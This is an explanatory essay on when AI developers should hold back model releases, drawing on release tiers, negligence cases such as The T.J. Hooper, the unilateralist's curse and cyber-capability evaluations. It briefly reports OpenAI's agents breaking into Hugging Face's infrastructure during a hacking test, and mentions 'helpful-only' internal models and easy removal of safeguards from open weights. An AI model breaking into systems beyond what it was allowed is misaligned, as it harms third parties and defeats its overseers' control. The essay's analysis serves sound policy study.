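# When AI Developers Should Release More Cautiously Than Their Peers

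## What holding back means and what AI developers normally do before release

AI developers decide when to release each model they train, to whom and in what form. (A model is a program that has learned its behaviour from data, such as the one behind a chatbot.) Usually they do about what other developers do. But sometimes a company delays a working model that customers want, or gives only a few users access, because it worries about what people might do with the model or what the model might do unprompted.

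OpenAI's handling of voice cloning is a simple case of holding back. In late 2022 the company built Voice Engine, a model that reads text aloud in a particular person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI later said that it used the model for ChatGPT's voice feature from September 2023 and, from that November, for a text-to-speech service with six preset voices made with professional actors. It held back the function that copies any voice a customer supplies. A small group of partners tested that function privately, and in March 2024 OpenAI announced in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) that it would preview the technology but not release it widely. It cited the risk of misuse and noted that this was an election year.

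Other companies offer much the same ability to the public. According to *Clone your voice in every language, in minutes*, by the speech company ElevenLabs, anyone who opens a free account can upload one to five minutes of audio and have a clone in seconds. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, needs about a minute of speech. The Decoder's *xAI's new Custom Voices feature* describes a check in which the user reads out a passphrase so the system can confirm that both recordings come from the same person. OpenAI has loosened its own limits since 2024, and *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access. In late 2026, OpenAI still reserves cloning from a recording for "eligible customers", who must go through its sales team, though any developer can use its tool for inventing a voice from a written description.

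The *readiness norm* is what developers in a field usually require of a model before they release it, whether or not the requirement is written down. A *safety margin* is the extra testing, delay or restriction that one developer adds beyond that norm. In voice cloning, the norm is roughly an account, some terms of use and perhaps an identity check. OpenAI added a margin by choosing its users by hand for years. Because a margin is measured against the norm, a large margin over a lax norm may protect people less than a small margin over a strict one. Norms also change, so a measure that counts as a margin one year can be the norm the next.

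### The ladder of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a similar scale. Both sort releases mainly by the technical means of access. For a developer deciding how cautious to be, who gets access matters as much, and four levels cover most decisions: internal use, vetted access, general availability and open weights. These levels differ most in how much of a release the developer can later reverse.

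At the lowest level of release, only the developer's own staff and systems run the model. The company can stop it, retrain it or cut off access to it at any time, but cannot undo what it has already done. Internal use can also affect people outside the company. In 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* links the incident to a wider change of mood in the laboratories.

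Vetted access means releasing a model only to people or organisations the developer has checked and approved. Under Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, for example, Google runs background checks on organisations that want its models for cyber defence. Those it accepts must limit the model to their internal security teams, track which employees use it, and not share access with anyone else. The developer can cut off a partner that breaks the terms, but the partner will still know about any software flaws the model has already found.

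With general availability, anyone who signs up or pays can use the model, but it still runs on the developer's servers. Users reach it through an app or an API, which lets other software send requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits the researcher Toby Shevlane with naming this arrangement "structured access", in which every request passes through an interface the developer controls, so the developer can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. On 12 June 2026, for example, Anthropic switched off two of its Claude models for all customers on the day it received a government order. But users keep the answers they have already collected, including any that a competitor has gathered to train its own model, a practice known as distillation.

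Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is the most open form of release. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without the developer, and the company cannot recall the copies once it has published them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that users can fairly easily remove most safeguards (the measures that stop a released model from being misused or from acting without authorisation), and that careful filtering of the training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove. For this reason, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) emphasises what a developer does before publication.

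### The readiness norm in late 2026

Much of today's norm is written down. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies for their most capable models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, defined in advance, that call for stronger safeguards.

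A developer typically starts by describing a way in which a model could cause severe harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon. It then sets the level of ability at which that danger becomes serious. OpenAI has two such levels. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known threat, and "Critical" if it can, for instance, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. During training and before release, staff and outside experts test the model against these descriptions. They try to find everything it can do, because a less thorough test would understate the danger. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a model at the High level, and during development as well for a model at the Critical level. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is also based on capability levels.

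These policies vary between companies. METR counted nine companies with conditions for halting a release and eight with conditions for halting development, while xAI says it "may utilize" its thresholds and procedures. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, now requires large frontier developers (companies training models at or near the highest capability of the day) to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

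Developers also publish a system card, or model card, describing a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The custom is strong enough that when Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a card, critics accused it of breaking public commitments, as Fortune (2025) reported. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* now lists a card for Gemini 3.8 Flash dated 2 September 2026, the same day that The Next Web's *Google releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and a cybersecurity variant limited to governments* (2026) covered the launch. Testing by outsiders is also common, but it is harder to inspect. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Fortune (2026) that the company had put its new model GPT-6 Astra through a "standard testing process" with the government, but declined to explain the process.

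Developers then release the model, often in phases. OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations in an access programme and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT customers and API developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

The newest part of the norm is a separate tier for the strongest cyber abilities, above all the ability to find unknown flaws in software and turn them into working attacks. Defenders want this ability so they can repair the flaws, and attackers want it so they can exploit them. Anthropic sells one model in two forms. It describes Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 as the version for a small number of trusted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases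 Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that if a Fable 5 user asks for something in a risky area, the system passes the request to an older and weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a similar pairing of a public Fable with a Mythos for vetted organisations. OpenAI limits Astra's most advanced cyber functions to selected testers and partners, and Google keeps Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber for trusted testers and governments.

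This tier quickly became ordinary. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale in April 2026, it stated in its *System Card* (2026) that its own safety policy had not required the decision, which made the restriction a safety margin in the strict sense. Five months later, all three companies had some version of the same restriction, so a developer that adopts one now is mostly matching its peers.

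In 2019, AI researchers commonly published their code and trained models along with their papers, and keeping the weights private needed a justification. OpenAI offered one in February of that year, when it withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company called this decision an experiment and said it was unsure that it was right. The decision was controversial. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended it, while *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep the weights of their leading models private, and hardly anyone considers this cautious.

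### Four things that look like restraint

By itself, a late or narrow release is weak evidence of caution. Companies also hold models back for other reasons, and they have some incentive to describe those reasons as concern for safety.

A developer may delay a release because the model isn't good enough. In March 2026, Meta postponed a model called Avocado from that month to at least May. Reuters, citing a New York Times report, attributed the delay to the model's performance, which fell between that of Google's Gemini 2.5, then a year old, and Gemini 3.

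A company may also hold back a model because it lacks the computing power to serve everyone who wants it. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reported that sceptics suspected this of Mythos Preview; Anthropic replied that its motive was purely safety. In April, outsiders could not easily tell the two explanations apart. Since June, Anthropic has sold the same underlying model to the general public as Fable, so a shortage cannot be the main reason it still vets customers for Mythos. How much a shortage influenced the original decision remains unclear.

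Commercial secrecy is harder to rule out. A company may prefer to keep its best model for its own research, or fear that rivals will distil it. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked researchers what laboratories would do with models able to carry out AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. One predicted that a laboratory would sell cheaper models derived from its large base model but hold back the base model itself, because selling it would be uneconomic and invite distillation. To the public, holding back a model for these reasons would look the same as holding it back out of caution. A company can also have both commercial and safety motives. Organisations apply to Google's Fairwind Program through their Google Cloud account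 team, so the vetting also serves as a sales channel.

Finally, a government may have ordered the restriction. The clearest example is from June 2026, when the US government barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, identified the order as export controls from the Commerce Department, and a notice quoted by Willison (2026) shows that the department lifted them on 30 June. Anthropic had judged Fable 5 ready and released it three days before the order, so the restriction was not the company's choice.

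A rough way to tell whether a developer is deliberately holding back is to ask what would have to change before it released the model. It is holding back if it could release the model today and would gain by doing so, but is waiting for the danger to shrink or the safeguards to improve.

### Withheld from the public, used inside the company

A developer may already be using a model that the public can't have. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced that it would not sell the model generally. Before giving them access, Anthropic held a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. It was the first review that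 Anthropic had arranged before internal use of a model.

Models inside a company often run with fewer restrictions and wider permissions than the public versions. Kwon and Casper mention "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and systems that can change code or start training runs. Outsiders know little about how common this is, so *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls its own account of looser internal safeguards speculative. Customers and journalists can notice when a public product misbehaves, but they don't see internal systems. The law only partly makes up for this lack of outside scrutiny. The California act and New York's RAISE Act both address internal use but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined, and a 2025 federal bill would let regulators enforce its rules only after a company had released the system externally.

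A model used internally can also help develop its successor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described Claude as playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude". A company can therefore delay releasing a model while using it to speed up its own research. Developers have begun to apply some caution to internal use too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports stricter isolation for Astra and similar models, monitoring of everything they do, and an alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model acts as its developers intend) that can block internal use.

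### The main cases

The table lists the main cases since 2019. A restriction counts as ended once the general public could get the model or a close equivalent from the same developer.

| Developer and model | Date | Form of restriction | Date it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 | February 2019 | Full weights withheld; larger versions published in steps | November 2019 |
| OpenAI, Voice Engine | March 2024 | Voice cloning for selected partners only | Not fully ended; wider access from December 2025 |
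| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Before August 2025 | Tests for misuse and tampering before publishing the weights | August 2025 |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Vetted partners only, for cyber defence | June 2026, through Fable 5 with added safeguards |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | August 2026 | Parts of training and release delayed | September 2026; strongest cyber functions still limited |

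## Deciding that the usual standard is too low

A developer that adds a safety margin has concluded that its peers do too little. It may be right, or just more nervous. Courts have faced a similar question for more than a century in negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Defendants often argue that they followed the usual practice in their trade, and judges must decide how much weight to give that.

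### Two tugs and an eye test

The case that American law students read on this point concerns two tugs, the T.J. Hooper and the Montrose, which left Virginia for the north in March 1928, each towing three barges of coal. A gale caught them off New Jersey, and each tug lost its last barge. The government broadcast weather forecasts by radio twice a day, and four other tugs on the same route had already taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. The Hooper and the Montrose carried only their captains' private radio sets, which didn't work.

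Two courts ruled against the tugs' owner, for different reasons. The trial judge, Coxe, relied on custom in *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp*. One captain had testified that 90% of coastal tugs carried radios, and Coxe concluded that the practice was almost universal and that the owner had a duty to match it. On appeal, Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, found no such custom, because only one company supplied its tugs with radios and the rest left that to their crews. He still upheld the ruling. Reasonable care is usually the same as common practice, he wrote, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, so courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

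Lawyers cite the case for that broad claim, though Hand did not strictly need it to decide the case. Some tugs had radios and some did not, and he said that when practice is divided in this way, a court can at least conclude that the careful ones were right and "the others too slack". This narrower point fits AI in 2026, because most of the safety policies that METR compared set conditions for halting a release. A company without such conditions can hardly cite standard practice in its defense.

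The facts also supported Hand's ruling. A radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and both captains admitted that they would probably have gone into harbor if they had heard the forecast. A court in a later case followed his reasoning where the facts supported it less well.

Barbara Helling was 32 when her eye doctors discovered that she had glaucoma, a disease that destroys the optic nerve. They had treated her for years and blamed her symptoms on her contact lenses. By the time they tested her eye pressure in 1968, she had lost almost all her peripheral vision. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 had the disease. The Washington Supreme Court still found the doctors negligent. Hunter (1974), in *Helling v. Carey*, quoted Hand and reasoned that the test was simple, cheap and harmless, while the damage it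 could prevent was devastating.

The decision drew heavy criticism. Peizer (1975), in *Physicians and Surgeons*, argued that the judges had misunderstood the medicine, because the test can injure the cornea and high pressure does not always mean glaucoma. He also doubted that the rule had any natural limit, since doctors have many cheap, safe tests for rare diseases and might order all of them if they feared lawsuits. The state legislature passed a statute in 1975 to undo the ruling.

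Later evidence supports the critics on the medical question. In *Primary Open-Angle Glaucoma* (2022), the US Preventive Services Task Force found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening adults without symptoms, even those over 40. Across 13 studies, the pressure test detected 48% of glaucoma cases and wrongly flagged 6% of people without the disease. If those rates held for younger patients, testing 25,000 of them would produce about 1,500 false alarms and have roughly an even chance of catching the one real case. The case before the court involved a patient with glaucoma and none of the people who would get false alarms.

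*Helling* therefore shows that anyone who overrides a norm needs accurate facts about how often the precaution works and how much harm it does when it goes wrong. An AI developer usually knows its own tests better than a court knows medicine, but it can make the same mistake. An extra safety test that flags a great many harmless models is a serious burden, even if it costs little to run.

The law has nonetheless moved towards Hand's view, even in medicine. Washington's supreme court later read another state statute as confirming *Helling*, according to LexPlug's *Harris v. Groth*. In 2024 the American Law Institute (ALI), a private body whose summaries of the law influence American courts, revised its standard for medical negligence. ALI's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) explains that juries may now sometimes override medical custom, though many courts will still rely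 on custom.

Following the norm gives technology companies limited legal protection. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported cases and found that courts almost never treat compliance with a standard as conclusive. Breaking a standard rarely loses a case by itself either, although according to Lawfare, courts generally count it as strong evidence of negligence. Hurwitz and Lu expect judges to give AI standards even less weight, because companies are writing them before anyone has much experience of accidents. Courts are already hearing claims about the decision to release. According to fathomai, the court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* let a negligence claim proceed on the allegation that a chatbot's developers knew of its risks when they offered it to the public.

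### Weighing the burden against the harm

Hand offered a formula for deciding how much care is due when custom doesn't settle it. The case was about another barge, the Anna C, which broke loose in New York Harbor in January 1944, struck a tanker and sank. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have called nearby tugs for help, and their pumps would have kept the barge afloat.

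Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, asked whether the owner should have kept someone on board. The answer depended, he wrote, on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who skips a precaution is liable if

B < P × L.

The probability of an accident was high in a crowded wartime harbour, so Hand held that the barge's owner should have had an attendant aboard during working hours. He left open whether custom should decide if one was needed at night.

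The same calculation applies to a release delay. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company could ship a model today or spend four more weeks testing and repairing it. Waiting would cost the company $30 million in profit and its customers $10 million in benefits, for a total of $40 million. The company estimates a 2% chance that the model causes $5 billion of harm, and thinks the extra work would halve that chance. Only the percentage point that the delay removes counts in its favor, because the other remains either way. One percent of $5 billion is $50 million, which exceeds the $40 million cost, so the delay is worthwhile.

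If the extra work would cut the risk only to 1.5%, the benefit falls to $25 million and the company should ship. The break-even point is a reduction of 0.8 percentage points, and nobody can estimate the chance of a rare disaster that finely. A board therefore can't decide by the formula alone, but can use it to see which number the decision depends on and to avoid crediting a delay with preventing all of a risk when it would prevent only part. A delay also achieves less if people can get the same ability elsewhere, which is the question of marginal risk.

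### Why a release norm may be too low

The example also shows how a whole field can settle on too little care. Suppose the company would pay for only a tenth of any harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, while outsiders bore the rest. The delay is then worth $5 million to the company and costs it $30 million, so it ships. Its competitors have the same incentives, so they also ship without the delay, and this becomes the norm for readiness.

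In criticising *Helling*, Peizer wrote that business customs often follow profit alone, whereas courts had assumed that medical customs reflect concern for the patient. AI companies employ safety staff who worry about the public, but release schedules also depend on revenue and competition, so the companies are probably closer to the tug owners than to the doctors.

A second weakness is that most of the evidence comes from the company that wants to release the model, which usually chooses the tests, runs them and writes the system card. The ALI Adviser adds that the prospect of being sued may discourage frontier developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, since finding a danger also creates a record that the company knew about it. A norm can then look well supported mainly because few people have looked for evidence against it.

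The least cautious company also tends to set the norm. Once one company has released a model, its rivals lose customers by waiting, and what the first company did starts to look normal. Competition explains much of this, but the least cautious company would have too much influence even if every company cared only about the public good.

### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe what happens when several people can each take a step that affects everyone. Each judges honestly whether the step would do good, and each may be mistaken. A harmful step will be taken if even one of them wrongly judges it to be good. In one of their examples, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and the landowner Thomas Austin did so in 1859, thinking that a few would do little harm.

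Suppose that five developers, none of them greedy or careless, each have a model that is too dangerous to release, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one of them releases is 41%. With ten developers, it would be 65%.

In the paper's fuller model, each person sees the true value of the step plus a random error, and acts if the result looks positive. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a correction borrowed from auctions, where the winner is likely to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize, so sensible bidders bid less. Likewise, a developer should ask how good a release would be if its own estimate turned out to be the most favourable of all. When the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, they calculate that each of two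 people able to act should go ahead only if their estimate is above 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. Each developer should therefore want more evidence of safety when more developers could release.

One firm's restraint does less than this might suggest when the danger is an ability that spreads from whichever company ships first. If one of the five developers resolves never to release, the chance that somebody does falls only from 41% to 34%. But this calculation assumes that it doesn't matter which company releases, and for some harms it does. If a company's model has a flaw of its own, such as a tendency to delete its users' files, the company prevents that harm completely by holding the model back.

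The arithmetic is more useful for interpreting what rivals do. A single competitor's launch is weak evidence that launching is safe, though executives sometimes treat it as proof. In the example, if the model were dangerous, at least one of five developers would still launch it 41% of the time. Five independent judgments that the model is safe would be strong evidence, because all five would be wrong about a dangerous model only once in 100,000 times.

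Real developers are not independent, though. They use similar tests, hire from one another and read one another's system cards. If they all made the same errors, the chance of a wrong release would stay at 10% however many of them there were, but the fifth opinion would add nothing to the first. The tug captains were not independent either. One who took shelter admitted that seeing two other tugs head in had influenced him considerably.

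This doesn't show that the cautious firm is right. The 41% figure holds only if the release is harmful, which is usually the point in dispute. If the release would do good, having many developers helps, because one company's excessive caution matters little when another will ship. Bostrom and colleagues also point out that the curse works in reverse when any single member of a group can block something useful. A company might do this by vetoing a joint safety standard, but not by holding back its own release while others ship.

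Their remedy, the "principle of conformity", is meant to stop whoever has the most extreme opinion from deciding for everyone, though it may sound like advice to follow the readiness norm. Under one version, each party should do what it thinks a majority of those able to act would vote for. Taken literally, this would require a cautious developer to release if it expected most of its rivals to be in favour. But the paper notes that such a vote leaves out the people who would be affected, as well as those who thought the project a bad idea and so never acquired the means to carry it out. In AI, a vote among frontier developers would leave out nearly everyone who had doubts about building the models at all.

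### The case for following one's peers

A developer that is alone in worrying still has some reason to doubt its own judgement. Philosophers call this the problem of peer disagreement, or what you should believe when someone as well informed and capable as you reaches the opposite conclusion. Bostrom and colleagues cite the mathematician Robert Aumann's theorem that perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions cannot disagree. When people do disagree, at least one of those conditions has failed, and neither side can simply assume that the other is at fault.

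The argument has three premises when applied to a release. The first is that other developers have similar evidence and equally able staff. This is sometimes true. Anyone can observe how criminals use cloned voices, so a company that restricts voice cloning more tightly than its rivals is mostly weighing public facts differently, and it should take their disagreement seriously. But when Anthropic tested Mythos Preview in early 2026, it knew things about the model that its rivals could not know, so they were not its peers in judging it. A launch also doesn't reliably show what a company believes, because a company may have doubts and release a product anyway to make money.

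The second premise is that too much caution does harm, as the false alarms in *Helling* would have. Even a precaution that looks safe can do unexpected harm. In one trial that the USPSTF reviewed, frail elderly people whose vision was screened later had more falls than those who weren't screened, for reasons that remain unclear. In AI, if a company withholds a capable model from people who would have used it to find software flaws, those flaws may go unrepaired. Such harms belong in B, and they may well be large enough to rule out a particular delay. But they don't show that the existing norm is right unless somebody set the norm by weighing them. They may also be a reason to shorten a delay or narrow a restriction rather than abandon it.

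Finally, a claim of danger can be self-serving. Calling a model too dangerous to sell implies that it is powerful, and critics have accused several developers of using caution as advertising. A warning can also help a leading company if it encourages rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. So a board should discount warnings from staff or executives who stand to gain by them. It should also discount reassurances, since a company that calls its model safe usually has a product to sell. Because motives are hard to establish, it is more useful to ask whether outsiders can check the evidence and what the company is giving up by waiting.

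### A test for a board

The argument from peers is strongest when the evidence is public, the peers have reached their views separately and the precaution is expensive. It is weakest when the developer has found something in its own model that others haven't seen. A board deciding whether to go beyond the norm could ask five questions:

1. Do some capable peers already take this precaution? If so, the fact that others don't is a poor excuse. This comes from Hand's opinion in *The T.J. Hooper*.
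2. Is the harm severe and hard to reverse, and does the precaution reliably prevent it? A concurring judge in *Helling* set out roughly these conditions. The need to count false alarms comes from the decision's critics.
3. Does the harm that the precaution would prevent, to everyone, outweigh its full cost? This is the *Carroll Towing* formula. Counting only the part of the risk that a delay removes, and including customers' losses in the burden, are inferences about how to apply it to a release.
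4. Does the company know something that its peers don't? This is an inference from the conditions under which, according to Bostrom and colleagues, rational people should agree.
5. Can the company say what finding or safeguard would end the restriction, and could an outsider check it? This is an inference too, and it is there to catch self-serving claims.

A board should give the third question the most weight and use the other three to judge how far to trust its estimates. If the company has no special knowledge and no capable peer takes the precaution, the board should depart from the norm only when the benefits far outweigh the drawbacks. If the company's own tests have revealed a severe danger, the board can act on a smaller margin. This weighting is also an inference, because no court has yet ruled on how long an AI developer should wait.

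## Estimating what a delay would achieve

To decide whether a delay is worthwhile, a developer has to estimate how much harm it would prevent, which depends on what help is already available elsewhere. If criminals can get the same help from another model or a search engine, withholding the model protects nobody. The *marginal risk* of a release is the risk it adds beyond what already exists without it.

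*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a method for assessing open-weight models. The two sides of the debate over these models often assumed different things. Some researchers had warned that a language model could supply accurate information about dangerous pathogens, while others replied that the internet already did. In the paper's method, analysts first name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. They then describe the risk that exists without the model and the defences against it. After that, they look for evidence of how much risk the model adds, consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, and state their assumptions.

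When they checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps, they judged six incomplete. They also analysed two cases themselves. They concluded that open models added little to the danger from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. They found more added danger from fake sexual images of real people, because open models had made these much easier for non-experts to produce than Photoshop had, and the available defences looked weak. The finding about software flaws dates from February 2024 and is no longer reliable, because models have since become much better at hacking.

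The answer also depends on the baseline. An analyst can compare a release with the world as it stands, or with an alternative such as offering the same model through an API. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the API version is safe, since its safeguards can fail. They also say that their method can't determine whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the benefits of releasing or the downsides of not releasing. To evaluate a delay, an analyst also has to consider how long the added risk would last.

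### A formula for the value of waiting

The *protected window* is the time between the date a developer could have released a model and the date others can get the same ability elsewhere. During the window, holding back keeps the ability away from people who would misuse it. Afterwards, the delay still costs users something but no longer protects anyone. A simple formula combines these quantities:

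value of waiting = (h × s × T) − c

Here h is the harm per month that the release would cause if nobody could get the ability elsewhere, and s is the share of the ability, from 0 to 1, that people can't get elsewhere. T is the length in months of the protected window or the delay, whichever is shorter, and c is the benefit users forgo over the whole delay.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that misuse of a new model would cost the public $100 million a month. Existing tools already provide 40% of the ability, so s is 0.6. A five-month delay that fits inside the window then avoids $300 million of harm. If users would have gained $30 million a month from the model, they forgo $150 million, and the delay has a net benefit of $150 million.

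Now suppose a rival releases an equivalent model after one month. The delay avoids only $60 million of harm, so a company that waits the full five months leaves the public $90 million worse off. If it releases when the rival does, the public is $30 million better off. A company should therefore redo the calculation whenever a rival releases a model.

The formula treats the share s as constant, but s usually falls gradually as other models improve, so a careful estimate would calculate the effect month by month and add up the results. More seriously, the formula counts harm as prevented when a delay may only postpone it. Criminals who can't attack a hospital in May may attack it in October instead, unless the hospital has repaired its systems by then. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced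 models, describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reports that organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. That total overstates what the preparation time achieved, because finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it.

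Defenders can also lose from a delay, and c should include that loss. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, quoted in the same article, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. They may both be right about different defenders. A well-staffed security team loses a lot when it can't use the best model, whereas many hospitals would not have used it anyway. Giving selected defenders early access reduces c and, if none of them leaks or misuses the model, leaves the window open.

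### Mythos Preview against GPT-5.5

Mythos Preview is the best-measured case. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and limited access to about 40 organisations. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described it as a step up from earlier models in a field that was already improving fast. Anthropic expected it to take six to 18 months for another company to release a model with similar cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

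On 30 April, AISI reported its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was generally available through ChatGPT and the API. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives the figures. On AISI's hardest standalone security tasks, rated "expert", GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, had scored 52.4%. AISI also gave each model ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step exercise that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it three times and GPT-5.5 twice, while no earlier model had completed it.

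By that comparison the protected window lasted 23 days at most. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic could have skipped the extra caution.

Later tests fit Anthropic's forecast better. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview than the one AISI first tested completed the network simulation in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had managed before, in three of ten. By then, GPT-5.5 had completed the first simulation in three of ten attempts and had not completed the second. These samples are small. If the two models were equally good on the first simulation, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as six against three more than a third of the time.

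*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, provides broader evidence. It combines about 15 tests into a single cyber index. Most of the tests measure exploit development, which means turning a known software flaw into a working attack. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five.

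According to Epoch AI, the early comparisons misled people because some used the weaker version of Mythos Preview, and on several tests both models scored so close to the maximum that a difference could hardly show. The two intervals overlap, but Mythos Preview also does better on newer and harder tests, so I don't think the April tie shows equal ability.

A seven-month lead over the trend is more a forecast of the window than a measurement of it. It implies that a developer progressing at the usual pace would reach Mythos Preview's level around November 2026, with an interval of July 2026 to May 2027. The central estimate is near the low end of Anthropic's prediction.

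The lead was much less clear for finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of recorded serious flaws rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but many more people were looking because Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in credits. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws.

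For bug-finding, s was probably small from the start and withholding the model achieved little, but s was large for exploit development. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to develop exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for the restricted release. A developer should measure the window for the specific ability it is worried about, because an average over all cyber skills can hide such differences.

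### When anyone can download the ability

GPT-5.5 is a guarded public model, meaning anyone can use it, but only under OpenAI's safeguards. An attacker who downloads a model's weights can escape such safeguards, so a developer also needs to estimate a second window, which closes when an open-weight model reaches the same level.

In mid-2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on 70 short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On simulated networks it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November, though AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has few simulations. AISI therefore put GLM-5.2's lag behind closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2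 was probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks at its release, but well below the best closed American models.

Clark, in *Import AI 465*, took the AISI figures to mean that the gap between models someone can control and models that spread freely is shrinking. But even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model four to seven months behind can complete tasks only about 35% to 55% as long as those the leading models can complete. AISI also cautions that its lag figures don't predict when open-weight models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

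The next test came in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by the 27th. The British and American institutes assessed it together and found it better than GLM-5.2 but significantly below the leading closed models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It completed the network simulation in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit development, it scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so on about 20.

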